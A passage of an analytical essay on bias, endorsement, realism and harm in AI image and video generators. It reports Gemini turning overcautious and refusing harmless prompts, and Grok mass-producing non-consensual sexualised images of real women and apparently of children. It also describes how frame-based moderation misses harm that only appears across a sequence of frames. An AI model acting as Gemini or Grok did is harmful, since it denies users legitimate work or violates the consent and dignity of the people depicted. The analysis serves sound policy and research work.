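Later audits regularly cite two 2023 studies. In one, Federico Bianchi and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion simple, neutral prompts. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (Naik and Nushi, 2023) reports that the resulting pictures contained racial, class and gender stereotypes, some of them amplified, and linked particular groups with poverty, malnourishment or subordination. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) adds that explicitly asking for the opposite of a stereotype had little effect.

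The other study is *Stable Bias* (2023), by Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues. They did not want to assign a sex or race to people who don't exist, so they generated 2,040 pictures from prompts that named various genders and ethnicities, and sorted them by visual similarity into 24 clusters. Then they generated pictures of people in 146 professions and counted how many fell into each cluster.

They compared the results with US labour statistics. In the middle fifth of professions, women hold 47.1% of the jobs. Clusters that corresponded to the word "woman" contained 32.2% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures of these professions, 23.1% of Stable Diffusion 2's and 6.0% of those from OpenAI's DALL·E 2. In the professions with the most women, where they hold 86.8% of the jobs, the figures were 83.0%, 78.3% and 56.3%. Stable Diffusion 1.4 came close to the statistics for jobs that women dominate,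 but made balanced jobs look male. The comparison is approximate because the clusters group similar pictures rather than count women.

To test whether newer versions do better, Gupta and Brown made 2,000 pictures, covering 20 occupations, with each of four Stable Diffusion versions. The share of men was 77.0% in version 1.5, 77.3% in 2.1, 81.0% in SDXL and 70.1% in version 3 Medium. Even for the ten occupations they classed as historically female, men appeared in 57.6% of the pictures.

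These figures depend on DeepFace, a program that labels faces by sex, race and age, and Doh and colleagues give reason to doubt its labels. They ran DeepFace on faces whose sex the prompt had specified. On plain pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1, it labelled 99.6% of the men correctly but only 51.1% of the women. At those rates, DeepFace would label 77% of the faces as men in a set that was 56% men, and 77% is the share Gupta and Brown measured for that version.

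The researchers' own check suggests fewer errors. One of them labelled 50 pictures from all the models by eye and disagreed with DeepFace on two, whereas the error rate for version 2.1 would mean about one mislabelled picture in five. The true share for that version may be between 56% and 77%. The improvement in version 3 is also uncertain, because DeepFace recognised 76.5% of the women from the later version 3.5, and a generator could look fairer just because its faces are clearer.

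Changing the nationality has larger effects. Dehdashtian and colleagues used each of three generators to make 2,000 pictures of people from each of three countries. Turbans appeared on 27.3% of the Iranians generated by Stable Diffusion 2, 69% of those by Stable Diffusion 3 and 38.2% of those by FLUX.1, compared with 0.2% of Iranians in reality. Klassert and colleagues found that writing prompts in German instead of English raised the share of white faces in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's output from 68% to 97%.

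#### Commercial generators and video

In its 2025 addendum, OpenAI reports that for prompts about one person, such as "a doctor", 79% of the people GPT-4o's image feature drew were men, down from 86% for DALL·E 3, and 67% were white, down from 90%. These averages don't show how little the results for a single prompt vary. OpenAI ran each prompt 20 times, and only 46% of the prompts produced both men and women.

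Balestri tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 with the prompts "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by the word "photorealistic". Of 1,600 pictures from each generator, 93.7% of Gemini's showed women and 70.6% of GPT's showed men. The combined figure of 61.5% women obscures these opposite skews. If DeepFace mistook many women for men here too, GPT's share of men is too high, but that error can't explain Gemini's result. Small changes in wording had large effects on GPT Image 1.5, which drew men 99.2% of the time for "a human being" and 27.5% for "someone". About 96% of the people from both generators were white, and DeepFace classed none of Gemini's as Black or Asian.

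Video generators have similar defaults. For *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora*, Sun, Saxon and colleagues (2026) made 3,660 five-second clips with OpenAI's Sora. They turned frames from each clip into vectors and measured, for example, whether clips of engineers were closer to clips of men or of women. Across 17 occupations, the strength of the association with men correlated at 0.93 with men's share of the US workforce. The equivalent correlation for white workers was 0.83. *FAIRT2V* (2026) cites an earlier study of Sora that also found strong links between occupations and a particular gender.

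A high correlation means the occupations are in nearly the right order, but the shares can still be far off. For three male-dominated jobs, human raters saw men in more than 27 of 30 clips, while the vectors indicated only a small to medium association. Sun and colleagues suspect that work clothes distorted the measure.

#### Looks

Counts of men and women also miss how a generator draws them. Doh and colleagues generated 26,400 faces with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 Medium. Most of the prompts combined a sex and a race with a trait, such as "intelligent" or "untrustworthy". For each trait they calculated

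L = average distance to "unattractive" faces − average distance to "attractive" faces

where each distance is between two faces' vectors. A positive L means that the faces for a trait lie closer to the attractive ones. Intelligent, happy, sociable and trustworthy people had positive values and people with the opposite traits had negative ones, with almost no exceptions. In the newer version, women drawn without any trait also lay closer to the attractive faces on one of the two kinds of vector used, while men did not. The newer faces also looked younger.

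Nobody rated these faces for beauty, so the result concerns what the generator draws for the word "attractive". It still exposes a gap in all three standards as auditors usually apply them, because a generator could show the right number of women and make nearly all of them young and pretty. Traits can also affect the sex of the person shown. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues found men in 81.2% of pictures of successful people. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that attractive faces also skew the models that score pictures, so further training may not help with looks.

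### Hidden diversity prompts and the Gemini episode

Developers can also use prompt rewriting to correct a skewed default. If the system adds "female" or "Asian" to some requests for a chief executive, the pictures become more varied, and users normally don't see the addition.

OpenAI announced in July 2022 that it had added a technique to make the people in DALL·E 2's images more diverse. Its attempt to filter explicit pictures out of the training data had amplified bias, which gave it an extra reason to intervene. Luccioni and colleagues note that many observers suspected the technique added hidden words to prompts, but this was speculation. In their 2023 audit, DALL·E 2 was still the least diverse of the three systems. They had access only through OpenAI's interface, so they could not tell whether the system was changing their prompts. Keeping corrections secret makes it harder for outsiders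 to find out whether they work.

The best-known failure of a diversity correction came in February 2024, when Google added image generation to its Gemini app. Gizmodo (2024) reported that the app outraged many people with pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and with an apparent refusal to show white people. About three weeks after the launch, Google stopped the app from generating pictures of people.

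Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan explained the failure in a blog post, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned the feature to avoid violent images, sexually explicit images and depictions of real people. It also wanted the feature to be useful to people worldwide, so a request for football players or someone walking a dog should usually produce a range of people. But he wrote that a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should produce what the user asked for.

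Raghavan gave two reasons for the failure. The tuning for variety "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", which explains the soldiers and Vikings. Over time the model also became more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts. Raghavan didn't say whether the tuning involved training, hidden additions to prompts or both. Google first switched off pictures of people, and promised significant improvements and extensive testing before it switched them back on.

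Google's two aims were compatible, but it was hard to recognise which one applied to a given prompt. Neither "a German soldier in 1943" nor "someone walking a dog" mentions race or sex. Telling the two prompts apart requires knowledge of history, which a fixed rule about proportions does not take into account.

A workable correction would first keep whatever the user specified, then consider whether the time and place limit who could plausibly appear, and vary only what is still open. Under this procedure, a generator could rightly draw a Black Viking for a user who requests one for a play. Gemini's pictures were wrong because the system changed the subject's race without being asked and in a way that didn't fit the setting.

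OpenAI later tested for this kind of error with prompts such as "The founding fathers", for which it expected one demographic result. GPT-4o's image feature matched the expected result 97% of the time, and DALL·E 3 did so 92% of the time. OpenAI states that an explicit request should still override historical accuracy. Another prompt in the test, "A stereotypical Indian person", is a harder case because a picture that follows the prompt faithfully would show a stereotype.

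A developer can avoid Gemini's mistake without giving up variety, but can easily overcorrect. In Balestri's test, two years after the episode, a newer Gemini model drew almost only white people for prompts that called for a range of people. The test used Google's programming interface, so the results may not apply to the app.

#### Corrections that miss the context

Fixed corrections can fail in present-day scenes as well. Sun and colleagues added an instruction to avoid bias to their Sora prompts, adapted from one that Ganguli and colleagues wrote for language models in 2023. The instruction shifted the clips towards women and Black people whatever the subject. This reduced the skew for engineers and other jobs associated with men or white people. But nurses and elementary school teachers, already shown mostly as women, were shown as women even more often, and clips of janitors and postal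 workers shifted towards Black people, in line with an existing stereotype.

Correcting a bias for one word can fail when a prompt combines that word with others. Men made up 93% of the doctors generated by Stable Diffusion 2 and 78% of those generated by Stable Diffusion 3. Dehdashtian and colleagues suspect that the developers had balanced the training data for "doctor". But Stable Diffusion 3 generated only men for "Iranian doctor" and 98% men for "Indian doctor". Nobody can collect balanced pictures for every combination of job, nationality, age and setting.

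### What a language model can leave open

Language models stereotype too. One may call every surgeon in its stories "he" or give every nurse a woman's name. But a language model can also leave a chief executive's sex and race unstated, ask which country the user means, or mention that most American chief executives are men but many are not. A standalone image generator cannot ask questions. A multimodal chat model could ask before drawing, but people who want a quick picture may find the question annoying, and automated requests often have nobody to answer it.

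These options depend partly on the language. The usual German word for an accountant, "Buchhalter", is grammatically masculine. When Klassert and colleagues used such job titles in prompts, more than 80% of the faces from the generators Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and Playground v2.5 were male. It is debatable whether that is bias or fidelity to the prompt, since people also use the masculine form for accountants of any gender. A German writer can avoid choosing a gender by writing "Buchhalter\*in", which includes both forms, or by describing the work. When Klassert and colleagues described the work or asked for a group, the skew fell for all five generators but did not disappear.

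The difference in bias between text and pictures existed before image generators did. Balestri cites work by Guilbeault and colleagues, who found that gender bias on Google, Wikipedia and the film database IMDb was stronger in images than in the accompanying text. Developers train image generators on material of this kind, so the generators learn from the more biased of the two media.

This gives some support to the claim that pictures need their own standards, since a standard for text can often require the model to leave out what nobody asked about. Both standards could follow from one moral principle, such as not treating anyone as inferior because of their sex or race, but the principle alone doesn't provide the numbers that a standard for pictures needs.

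### Who should choose the default

Many people object that companies shouldn't choose a social ideal and build it into a product. The objection is a serious one, because a few companies now make pictures for a large part of the world, people disagree about what an ideal society looks like, and users asked for a picture rather than a lesson. The Gemini episode also makes it easy to imagine a company choosing badly.

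The standard reply is that leaving the default alone is also a choice. Developers choose the training data, the filters and the strength of guidance, and once they know that a prompt produces only men, they decide whether to release the generator anyway. Balestri's results support this reply. Given the same neutral words, one company's generator produced mostly women and the other's produced mostly men, so a company could not get a natural result by doing nothing.

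But the reply shows only that companies are responsible for their defaults, not which defaults they should choose. A critic could accept it and still argue that matching current statistics is the least partisan option. That position is reasonable for "an American chief executive", where the population is clear, but much weaker for "a cleaner" or "a person", where choosing a population already involves a judgment about whom the picture is for.

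OpenAI says there is no single correct balance. It aims to show a relevant range of people, lets users specify what they want, and hopes eventually to adapt open prompts to the user's location. Local defaults would spare users in Lagos or Jakarta pictures that look like California, but they could also leave minorities out of the pictures their own neighbours see. The nearly all-white results for German prompts are a crude and presumably unintended example of that omission.

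Companies can fix the worst cases before they settle the ideal. A set of 50 images of chief executives that shows only men fails whether the target is 31% women, 50% women or simply a variety of people. A company could therefore require its generator to show both sexes over many attempts at an open prompt, unless the setting calls for only one, and could publish the resulting defaults. Even someone who sees generators as mere instruments could accept this, as long as explicit requests still take priority. The requirement is modest, but by OpenAI's own count, GPT-4o's image feature failed a similar test on more than half of the prompts for a single person.

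## Depicting something and endorsing it

A generator can show a fair mix of people and still glorify something terrible. Suppose one user asks for a picture of a history lesson about Nazi Germany and gets schoolchildren looking at a swastika flag in a museum case. Another asks for a soldier carrying the flag and gets a poster of a handsome young man, seen from below against a sunrise. Both pictures contain a swastika, but only the poster seems to endorse Nazism, that is, to present it as good, admirable or worth imitating.

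A developer who wants to allow the museum scene and prevent the poster needs to know where the difference lies. A short argument suggests that developers need not worry about it at all:

1. Depicting something is not the same as endorsing it.
2. A generator only depicts.

So a generator endorses nothing.

Generators may well not endorse what they depict, since there is little evidence that they do. But people who argue this way often also want to conclude that the pictures themselves are neutral until somebody uses them. Whether that is right depends on what a picture can express on its own.

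### What a picture leaves open

Wittgenstein (1953), in *Philosophical Investigations*, imagined a picture of a boxer in a particular stance. Someone could use it to show a pupil how to stand or how not to stand, or to show how a particular man once stood in a particular place. Wittgenstein suggested calling such a picture a "proposition-radical", after the chemical term for a group of atoms that normally occurs as part of a larger molecule. The picture supplies the content, and how someone uses it determines whether it is an instruction, a warning or a report.

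Wittgenstein thought much the same about words. "Five slabs" can report how many slabs are in a pile or order someone to fetch five, even in the same tone. Words therefore depend on use, as pictures do. But language has ordinary words such as "don't" and "not" that usually make the difference clear, and pictures probably have no equivalent.

The communication scholar Sol Worth argued in a 1975 paper, "Pictures Can't Say Ain't", that pictures can't deny anything. As Gross (1980) explains in *Sol Worth and the Study of Visual Communications*, a painter can leave a person out of a scene, but every picture leaves out countless things, and nothing in it indicates which of them the painter means to deny. Worth added that a picture doesn't affirm the existence of what it shows either, and that by itself it is neither true nor false.

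"No smoking" signs look like an obvious counterexample to the claim that pictures can't express negation, but Worth classed them as a linguistic use of pictures, a special language that viewers have to learn. *Can pictures say no or not* concludes from a pilot study of advertisements that pictures can say "no". The disagreement seems to be partly about what counts as language rather than picture. A developer can leave it unresolved, because most people understand that a red bar across a swastika means rejection, however the bar is classified. They see only a swastika if neither a bar nor anything else in the image expresses that rejection.

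Captions often indicate whether a picture is meant to endorse what it depicts. Francisco Goya titled his print of people facing a firing squad "This is not to be looked at". With the title "Traitors", the same scene could justify the killing. Recent generators can write words like these into a picture, and a chat model can put them next to it, but anyone who crops or reposts the picture can leave them out.

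### How style and framing recommend an attitude

The heroic poster invites admiration without a caption, through its low camera angle, the sunrise and the soldier's good looks. The philosopher of art Berys Gaut holds that a work usually manifests an attitude by prescribing responses to the events it describes. A comedy that presents heartless cruelty as funny, for example, prescribes amusement at it. Gaut argues that an unethical response is never merited, and that prescribing an unmerited response is an aesthetic flaw. Noël Carroll makes the more modest claim that a work's immoral perspective sometimes stops audiences from responding as the work prescribes, and that this failure is the flaw.

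Stear rejects both arguments in *Fatal Prescription*, but the dispute is about whether immoral art is worse art, which doesn't affect the rules for a generator. The three philosophers largely agree on a point that does affect them, which is that the moral fault lies in the attitude a work expresses towards its subject, not in its choice of subject. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Criticism of Art* warns that conclusions about narrative art may not hold for music or for some of the fine arts. Those conclusions probably do hold for a picture of a soldier, because it shows a person doing something that viewers can admire or condemn.

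One of Stear's examples is the African Renaissance Monument, a 49-metre bronze statue outside Dakar. It shows a muscular man thrusting forward, with a small boy on one arm, and pulling along a scantily dressed woman with the other. Stear thinks the statue calls for awe and pride, and that its treatment of the woman as decoration undermines both. Size, posture and arrangement are enough to support this reading, although viewers with other assumptions might not share it.

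Stear also distinguishes two meanings of "prescribing a response". A work attempts to elicit a response when its design and content present that response as appropriate for someone engaging with the work. It endorses the response when it presents it as appropriate towards real people or things like those depicted. A horror comedy may draw laughs from a beheading without endorsing laughter at real ones. Käthe Kollwitz's lithograph of a helpless family and a dying child attempts to elicit sympathy for that family and also endorses sympathy for real families who suffer in this way.

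The distinction explains why the heroic poster is hard to judge. Its design invites admiration for the soldier, but if a film studio wants it as a prop for the wall of a 1930s office, nobody is recommending admiration for real Nazis. Stear points out that two works could look exactly alike while only one endorses an immoral view, because the other's author intended it as a very subtle satire.

If that is right, any program that checks only the finished picture has to treat the satire and the propaganda identically. It can search for low angles, sunlight and spotless uniforms, which are fair clues that a picture invites admiration, but it cannot reliably determine what the person who asked for the picture will do with it.

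### Testing the argument

Depicting something is different from endorsing it, although a picture can do both. The museum scene shows a swastika without endorsing it. A lesson about a massacre may have to show killing, and a rule against depicting atrocities would treat the teacher and the killers' admirers alike. Even in the heroic poster, the endorsement comes from the light and camera angle, and the flag alone would not convey it.

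Satire is also difficult to judge because it may look like endorsement. A cartoonist can mock the soldier by exaggerating his jaw and muscles, but if the exaggeration is too slight, some viewers will take the drawing for sincere propaganda. Stear describes works that deliberately invite a bad response, such as amusement at suffering, to make the audience ashamed of it. Viewers can usually find clues to the intent of such a work in its author's reputation or the place where they found it, but a generated picture on social media often lacks both kinds of clue.

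The distinction between depicting and endorsing is much less helpful for self-harm. Suppose a charity worker asks for a picture of a girl with scars on her arms for a leaflet about recovery, and the generator returns a beautiful figure in soft light who looks completely at peace. Nobody involved recommends self-harm, but the picture may still make injury attractive to a vulnerable viewer. If such pictures lead some people to hurt themselves, they will do so whatever the charity worker intended. How often this happens is an empirical question, but a developer can have good reason to avoid the glamorous treatment without accusing anyone of endorsing self-harm.

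A generator only depicts in the sense that it does not recommend a picture to anyone or take responsibility for it. It still contributes more than the subject. The prompt "A soldier carrying a Nazi flag" leaves open the height of the camera, the weather and the expression on the soldier's face. If the generator fills these in with a low angle and a sunrise, the flattering treatment is an unrequested detail, like the suit on the successful man.

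Researchers could measure glorification the way they measure other defaults. They could generate 50 pictures from a plain prompt for a soldier with the flag, ask people whether each one makes him look admirable, and repeat the test with soldiers from other armies. Audits have mostly counted which people and scenes appear, so they provide little evidence about whether generators tend to glorify what they show.

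Someone who sees generators as tools will hold the user responsible for publishing the poster. But a user who wanted a neutral illustration may not notice the camera angle, and an automated service may publish pictures nobody has looked at. The argument shows that generators endorse nothing, but not that their pictures are neutral.

### Quotation in words and in pictures

Writers have well-established ways to present a view without adopting it. A novelist can put a racist speech in a character's mouth, and a historian can report a Nazi claim and refute it in the next sentence. A language model can likewise quote a propaganda slogan, name its source and explain what is wrong with it.

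Pictures can also quote, using a setting that works roughly like quotation marks. The museum scene presents the flag as an exhibit, and a generator could draw the heroic poster pinned to a classroom wall beside a teacher's notes. A setting is easier to lose than quotation marks, because someone can crop the museum scene to show only the flag. People also quote sentences out of context, so the difference is one of degree.

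Text and images differ more sharply when the subject is a hateful symbol. A text can discuss the swastika at any length without displaying one, but a recognisable picture of a swastika displays it, even if the picture shows it in a museum case. Slurs are the closest equivalent in language, because quoting a slur in full also produces it. A policy for language models can therefore allow discussion of hateful symbols and seldom have to address their display, while a policy for image and video generators has to address it whenever such a symbol appears.

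The same principle can apply to text and images, for example that people may discuss and portray hateful movements but not promote them. The method for recognising promotion has to differ, however. A check on text can use quotation marks, attribution and rebuttal, while a check on a picture has to use the setting, the style and whatever the user has said about the purpose.

### Realism as apparent evidence

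On 9 August 1997, the British newspaper *The Mirror* printed a front-page photograph of Princess Diana and Dodi Fayed about to kiss. Someone had edited the photograph, which originally showed Fayed facing in a completely different direction. Emanuel Viebahn uses the case in *How pictures can lie* (Oxford University Press, 2019) to argue that people can use pictures to lie as well as to mislead.

Viebahn's argument relies on commitment. Someone who says "I have to work late" to suggest he'll miss a party can later insist that he never said he would miss it, which he couldn't do if he had said "I'm not going". Viebahn thinks that by printing the edited picture, the newspaper committed itself to the claim that the couple had faced each other, and could not credibly deny having made it. Using a genuine photograph of two people face to face to suggest that they were talking would be misleading,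 but arguably not a lie.

On Viebahn's account, people can use pictures to make assertions, and whoever publishes a picture as a record of events makes the assertion. A generator that produces a fake picture of a kiss has asserted nothing, and neither has a user who never publishes it. This account identifies who lied, but viewers can also form false beliefs when nobody has lied to them.

Worth and Gross distinguished between things people interpret as natural events, such as a tree bending in the wind before a storm, and things they interpret as messages that somebody designed. Gross applies this to film. Viewers who think a camera caught people unawares draw conclusions about those people's characters and feelings, whereas viewers who know a scene was scripted rely on what they know about drama. Worth and Gross stressed that all film is partly designed, since somebody chose what to shoot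 and how to edit it. A photorealistic fake is an extreme case, because somebody or something produced every part of it, yet viewers take it for a recording of a real event.

Some of this trust is justified for photographs. In his 1984 paper "Transparent Pictures", the philosopher Kendall Walton argued that people literally see things through photographs, much as they do through mirrors. If the scene had been different, the photograph would have been different too, whatever the photographer believed, whereas a sketch depends on what the artist thought was there. A generated picture looks like a photograph, but its content depends on a prompt, random noise and training rather than on a scene.

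Another philosopher, Regina Rini, argued in "Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop" (2020) that recordings also help keep people honest, because a speaker who might be being recorded has a reason to be careful. Convincing fakes weaken that incentive and make genuine recordings easier to dismiss. If so, fakes can do damage even among people who are never fooled.

Neither Walton nor Rini mentions approval in their arguments, so a picture can be acceptable in what it endorses and still mislead as evidence. For example, a realistic invented photograph of a real massacre, made to teach children that it was wrong, plainly condemns the killing. But it could later circulate as an archive photograph, and once someone exposed it as fake, deniers could use it to cast doubt on the genuine ones. A charcoal drawing of the same scene would carry much less risk. A heroic Nazi poster in a painted style may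 glorify Nazism, but nobody will mistake it for a record of an event.

The two tests can also give different results when the scene is innocent. *SafeGen-Bench* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who supplies pictures of two presidential candidates and asks for a video of them hugging. Neither the pictures nor the instruction would look suspicious alone, but the video could mislead voters about both politicians. A cartoon of the same hug would be ordinary political comment.

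An image or video generator can make almost any scene look as if a camera recorded it, whereas ordinary prose seldom looks like a mechanical record of what it describes. This is a good reason for standards for pictures to depend on style as well as content. People can also forge written evidence, such as an email or a court record. As more viewers learn what generators can do, a single fake may persuade fewer of them, though genuine photographs will probably lose credibility too.

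### What video adds

Film-makers can use the order of shots to comment on what they show. In *Strike*, Sergei Eisenstein cut from a factory foreman who had informed on strikers to a close-up of a jackal. Audiences understand that the man is like a jackal, although neither shot alone implies this. Video can also show consequences. A scene of self-harm works as a warning if it leads to a frightened family in a hospital corridor, but it may encourage self-harm if it leads to calm and admiring friends.

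In video, music can make a march seem glorious or sinister, and a narrator can state that what viewers are seeing was a crime. Video with speech therefore has much of what Worth thought pictures lacked, including the word "not". Speech can also make harmless footage hateful, for example if a voice describes the residents of an ordinary street as vermin. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) accounts for this by instructing an automatic judge to consider speech, other noises and background sound, and to assess the text, the media and their combination separately.

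#### Harm that no single frame contains

*T2VSafetyBench* (2024), an early safety test for video generators, included temporal risks among its 12 categories. *VMDT* (Potter, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a temporal risk as harmful content that emerges only when someone views the frames in sequence. It also tests for rapid flashing, which can trigger seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy. Flashing can injure a viewer whatever the video depicts, so analyzing the video's message would not reveal the danger.

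Potter and colleagues gave seven video generators 780 prompts, some openly harmful and others disguising a harmful purpose. The average share of harmful videos ranged from 10% for Nova Reel to 40% for Pika. Both models are closed, so closed access did not guarantee safety. The disguised prompts led to fewer harmful videos, which Potter and colleagues attribute to the generators' limited ability rather than better safeguards.

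Videos that start from a picture pose a related problem. Ma and colleagues paired 392 starting pictures with prompts that could together lead to a harmful video, and tested five generators on them. GPT-4o scored the results, giving higher scores to less safe videos. In the category that includes self-harm, the scores ranged from 15.8 for Kling 1.0 to 70.8 for CogVideoX. Kling scored 40.0 for quality in that category, against 70.0 for CogVideoX, so some of its apparent safety may come from failing to produce what the prompt described. All five generators are now several versions old, and the scores do not distinguish videos that warn against self-harm from videos that glamorise it.

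The clearest evidence that order matters comes from Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *The Temporal Moderation Gap*. A common way to check a video is to score its frames separately and block the clip if any score is too high. If s(f) is the harm score of a frame f, then

score of the clip = max[s(f₁), s(f₂), …, s(fₙ)]

A check that scores each frame separately and uses only the largest score gives the same result if the frames are shuffled. Suppose one person drops a tablet into a glass and another then drinks from it. Each frame looks innocent, and the check cannot distinguish this poisoning from a clip in which the drinking comes first and no one is poisoned.

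Cao and colleagues showed 110 people clips that had passed a check of this kind. The participants blocked 70.6% of the clips in their original order, 16.0% of the same clips with the frames shuffled, and 5.0% of a set of harmless clips. Shuffling makes any action hard to follow, so part of the drop from 70.6% to 16.0% may reflect confusion. The check had also covered only 8 of each clip's 97 frames, and about a third of the clips that passed contained an unsafe frame it had missed. Checking every frame would catch those clips, but catching the others requires a check that takes frame order into account. A trial version of such a check scored clips above their shuffled versions about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

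Cao and colleagues built their checks from public software because outsiders cannot inspect the ones commercial services use. Their result applies to any check that ignores order, but it doesn't show how many companies still use one.

#### Whether a model can recognise the message

A multimodal model that watches the whole clip might do better. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *HarmVideoBench*, tested 19 such models on 1,379 harmful videos, most of them from existing research collections, YouTube and Bilibili. Each video came with three multiple-choice questions, which separate what is visible from what the clip conveys and from what a viewer needs to know already:

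| What the question tests | Example | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that is plain in the clip | A hateful slogan on the screen | 96.0% | 98.9% |
| The message of the clip | Narration that mocks a victim, or editing that glorifies violence | 84.6% | 97.5% |
| Knowledge from outside the clip | A gesture that is hateful only in one community | 65.8% | 96.2% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average score among the general-purpose models. It was nearly as good as people at recognising what a clip showed but clearly worse at working out its message, which is usually what conveys praise or ridicule. Random guessing would score about 25%. The people were trained annotators who knew the test's rules, so ordinary viewers would probably score lower. The models received only 12 frames and a transcript of each video, which left out music and most of a speaker's tone. Newer models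 may well have narrowed the gap.

Since every video in the test was harmful, the results also don't show how often a model would mistake a documentary for propaganda, which a company needs to know if it wants to allow education about atrocities. A better test of this would pair clips of the same events, one condemning them and the other celebrating them.

### How OpenAI drew the line in 2025

OpenAI added native image generation to ChatGPT in March 2025. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Joanne Jang, who led the company's work on model behaviour, explained that it was moving from blanket refusals on sensitive subjects to a more precise approach aimed at preventing real-world harm. Jang gave images special weight because they are "visceral" and cross language barriers, but also argued that companies tend to overlook the value of jokes and other everyday uses.

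The rule on hate symbols closely follows the distinction between depiction and endorsement. OpenAI decided not to ban swastikas outright, since they appear in educational and cultural settings, and said it was working on better ways to identify and refuse harmful misuse. The museum scene should be acceptable under this policy. The heroic poster is harder to judge because the decision depends on what the user has said about its purpose.

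Jang's example of "offensive" edits shows that refusals can express values too. An earlier version of the model had declined to make a person heavier or to make someone's eyes look more Asian. These refusals unintentionally implied that being heavy or looking Asian was offensive. Allowing such edits removes that implication, though a user could still request one to mock a classmate. As with Wittgenstein's boxer, the same picture can be used for different purposes, and the mockery lies in how the user uses it.

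OpenAI's policy on public figures gave some weight to the wishes of the person depicted, rather than relying on endorsement. The company did not want to decide who was important enough for special protection, so it created a list that people could join if they did not want its models to depict them. The list applies whether the picture is flattering or not, but it helps only those who know about it. For people under 18, OpenAI chose tighter limits, even though they were less precise.

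None of Jang's four examples depends on whether a picture looks like a photograph. The company may have covered realism elsewhere, but the omission is notable in an explanation of image policy, because a realistic fake can mislead people without containing a hate symbol or an offensive edit.

The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* suggests that more permissive competitors such as xAI, and political pressure on AI companies to be "less woke", probably also influenced the policy. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) welcomed the change in a blog post with the same title as Jang's essay. He wrote that when OpenAI had the only models worth using, it had felt as though San Francisco's values "were being pushed on the entire world".

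Jang similarly said that the employees of AI companies should not be the arbiters of what people may create. But a company that permits swastikas for education and refuses them for misuse still has to decide which requests are educational, and a more precise rule requires more of these decisions than a ban does. Jang expected OpenAI to revise its policies as it learned how people used the feature. A rule that depends on use needs such revision because most of what people do with a picture happens after it is generated.

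## Harm to the person shown

A person can wrong someone with a picture without endorsing anything or deceiving anyone. Suppose a man uploads a colleague's holiday photo, has a generator replace her clothes with transparent plastic, and posts the result labelled "AI-generated". Nobody believes she posed for it, and he may not be recommending anything. She still has a serious complaint, because he has turned her body into a sexual display without her consent.

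Something similar happened on a large scale around New Year 2026, when users of X asked Grok to undress women in photographs. Grok posted the results from its own public account, so people who saw them there could tell that an AI system had made them. Women still objected. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) quotes one who demanded the deletion of a picture of herself and added, "I didn't give you my permission". Her objection would hold even if no viewer had mistaken the picture for a photograph.

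### Consent, reputation and likeness

People may object to generated pictures of themselves for different reasons. A fake photo of a teacher drunk in class damages her reputation, and a clear label would prevent most of the damage. An advert in which an actor's generated double praises a watch may not hurt his reputation, but the company has used his likeness without permission or pay. If a generated picture shows a colleague nude, some people may think less of her and a website may earn money from her face. She would have a complaint even if neither happened, because she never consented to appear that way. Consent doesn't protect reputation, since a person who agrees to a nude picture can later lose a job because of it.

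The same picture can therefore be acceptable or not, depending on whom it shows and whether that person agreed. While women were complaining about Grok, Elon Musk posted pictures of himself in a bikini. DiResta and Szóka (2026), in *Grok, ‘Censorship,’ & the Collapse of Accountability*, point out that Musk, unlike the women, had chosen to post his pictures. If one identical twin agrees to appear in a lingerie advert and the other refuses, a single image file could be a picture of either. Which twin it shows depends on the source photograph and on what its maker says about it, and the pixels don't show who agreed.

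### What happened with Grok

The fullest official account is the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), which reports the findings of an investigation under Canada's federal privacy law. Grok's account on X could edit pictures on request from about April 2025. In July, xAI gave it a new model, Grok Imagine, which was better at preserving people's faces in edited pictures. On 23 and 24 December, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other users' pictures. The companies told the commissioner that they learned of the sexualised images on 28 December.

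The button was probably only part of the cause. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before. Users could also get Grok to post an altered picture of a woman under her posts. She received a notification for each picture, and DiResta and Szóka describe each notification as a new instance of harassment.

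#### How many pictures

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit. It drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January, and used an AI tool to help classify them. The counts appear in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The center classed 12,995 images as sexualised, and 101 of those appeared to show children. It then scaled these shares up:

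12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million

101 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 23,300

The second estimate rests on only 101 images, so sampling error means the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Sampling error in the first estimate is negligible.

The definition matters more, because the 3 million may include invented people and users who had edited photos of themselves. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the center counted realistic pictures of anyone in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, and did not look at the prompts. Two other counts support the general scale. Conger and colleagues analysed 525,000 images with two AI models, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 1.8 million images were sexualised pictures of women. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and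 Minors* (2026) reports that 53% of more than 20,000 images contained people in minimal clothing.

Researchers could measure how much clothing people wore in the images but not whether those people had agreed to the images, so none of these figures counts non-consensual pictures. X says that by 6 March it had removed 126 posts as child abuse material or non-consensual intimate images after reports from users in Canada, but that total leaves out any posts that nobody reported.

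#### Restrictions and continuing problems

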